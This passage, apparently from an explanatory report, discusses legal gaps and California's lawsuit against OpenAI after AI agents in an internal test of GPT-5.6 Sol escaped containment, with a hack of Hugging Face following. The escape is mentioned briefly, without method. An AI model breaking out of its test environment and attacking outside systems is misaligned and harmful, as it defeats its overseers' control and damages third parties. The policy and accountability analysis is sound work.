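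The law may not fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that it need not report an incident involving an unreleased model. That argument is weaker here because GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, though OpenAI was running it in an internal test. The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act has a similar exception for structured testing. The testing environment in this incident failed to contain the agents, so an exemption for work that began as a test would also exclude the harm that followed.

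California is instead using existing state law. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology without adequate "safeguards and monitoring" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct.

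OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The fact that other labs face the same problem does little to settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the evaluation in June. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations, but the case could produce evidence about that decision and the 7 July restart, which METR's investigation did not cover.
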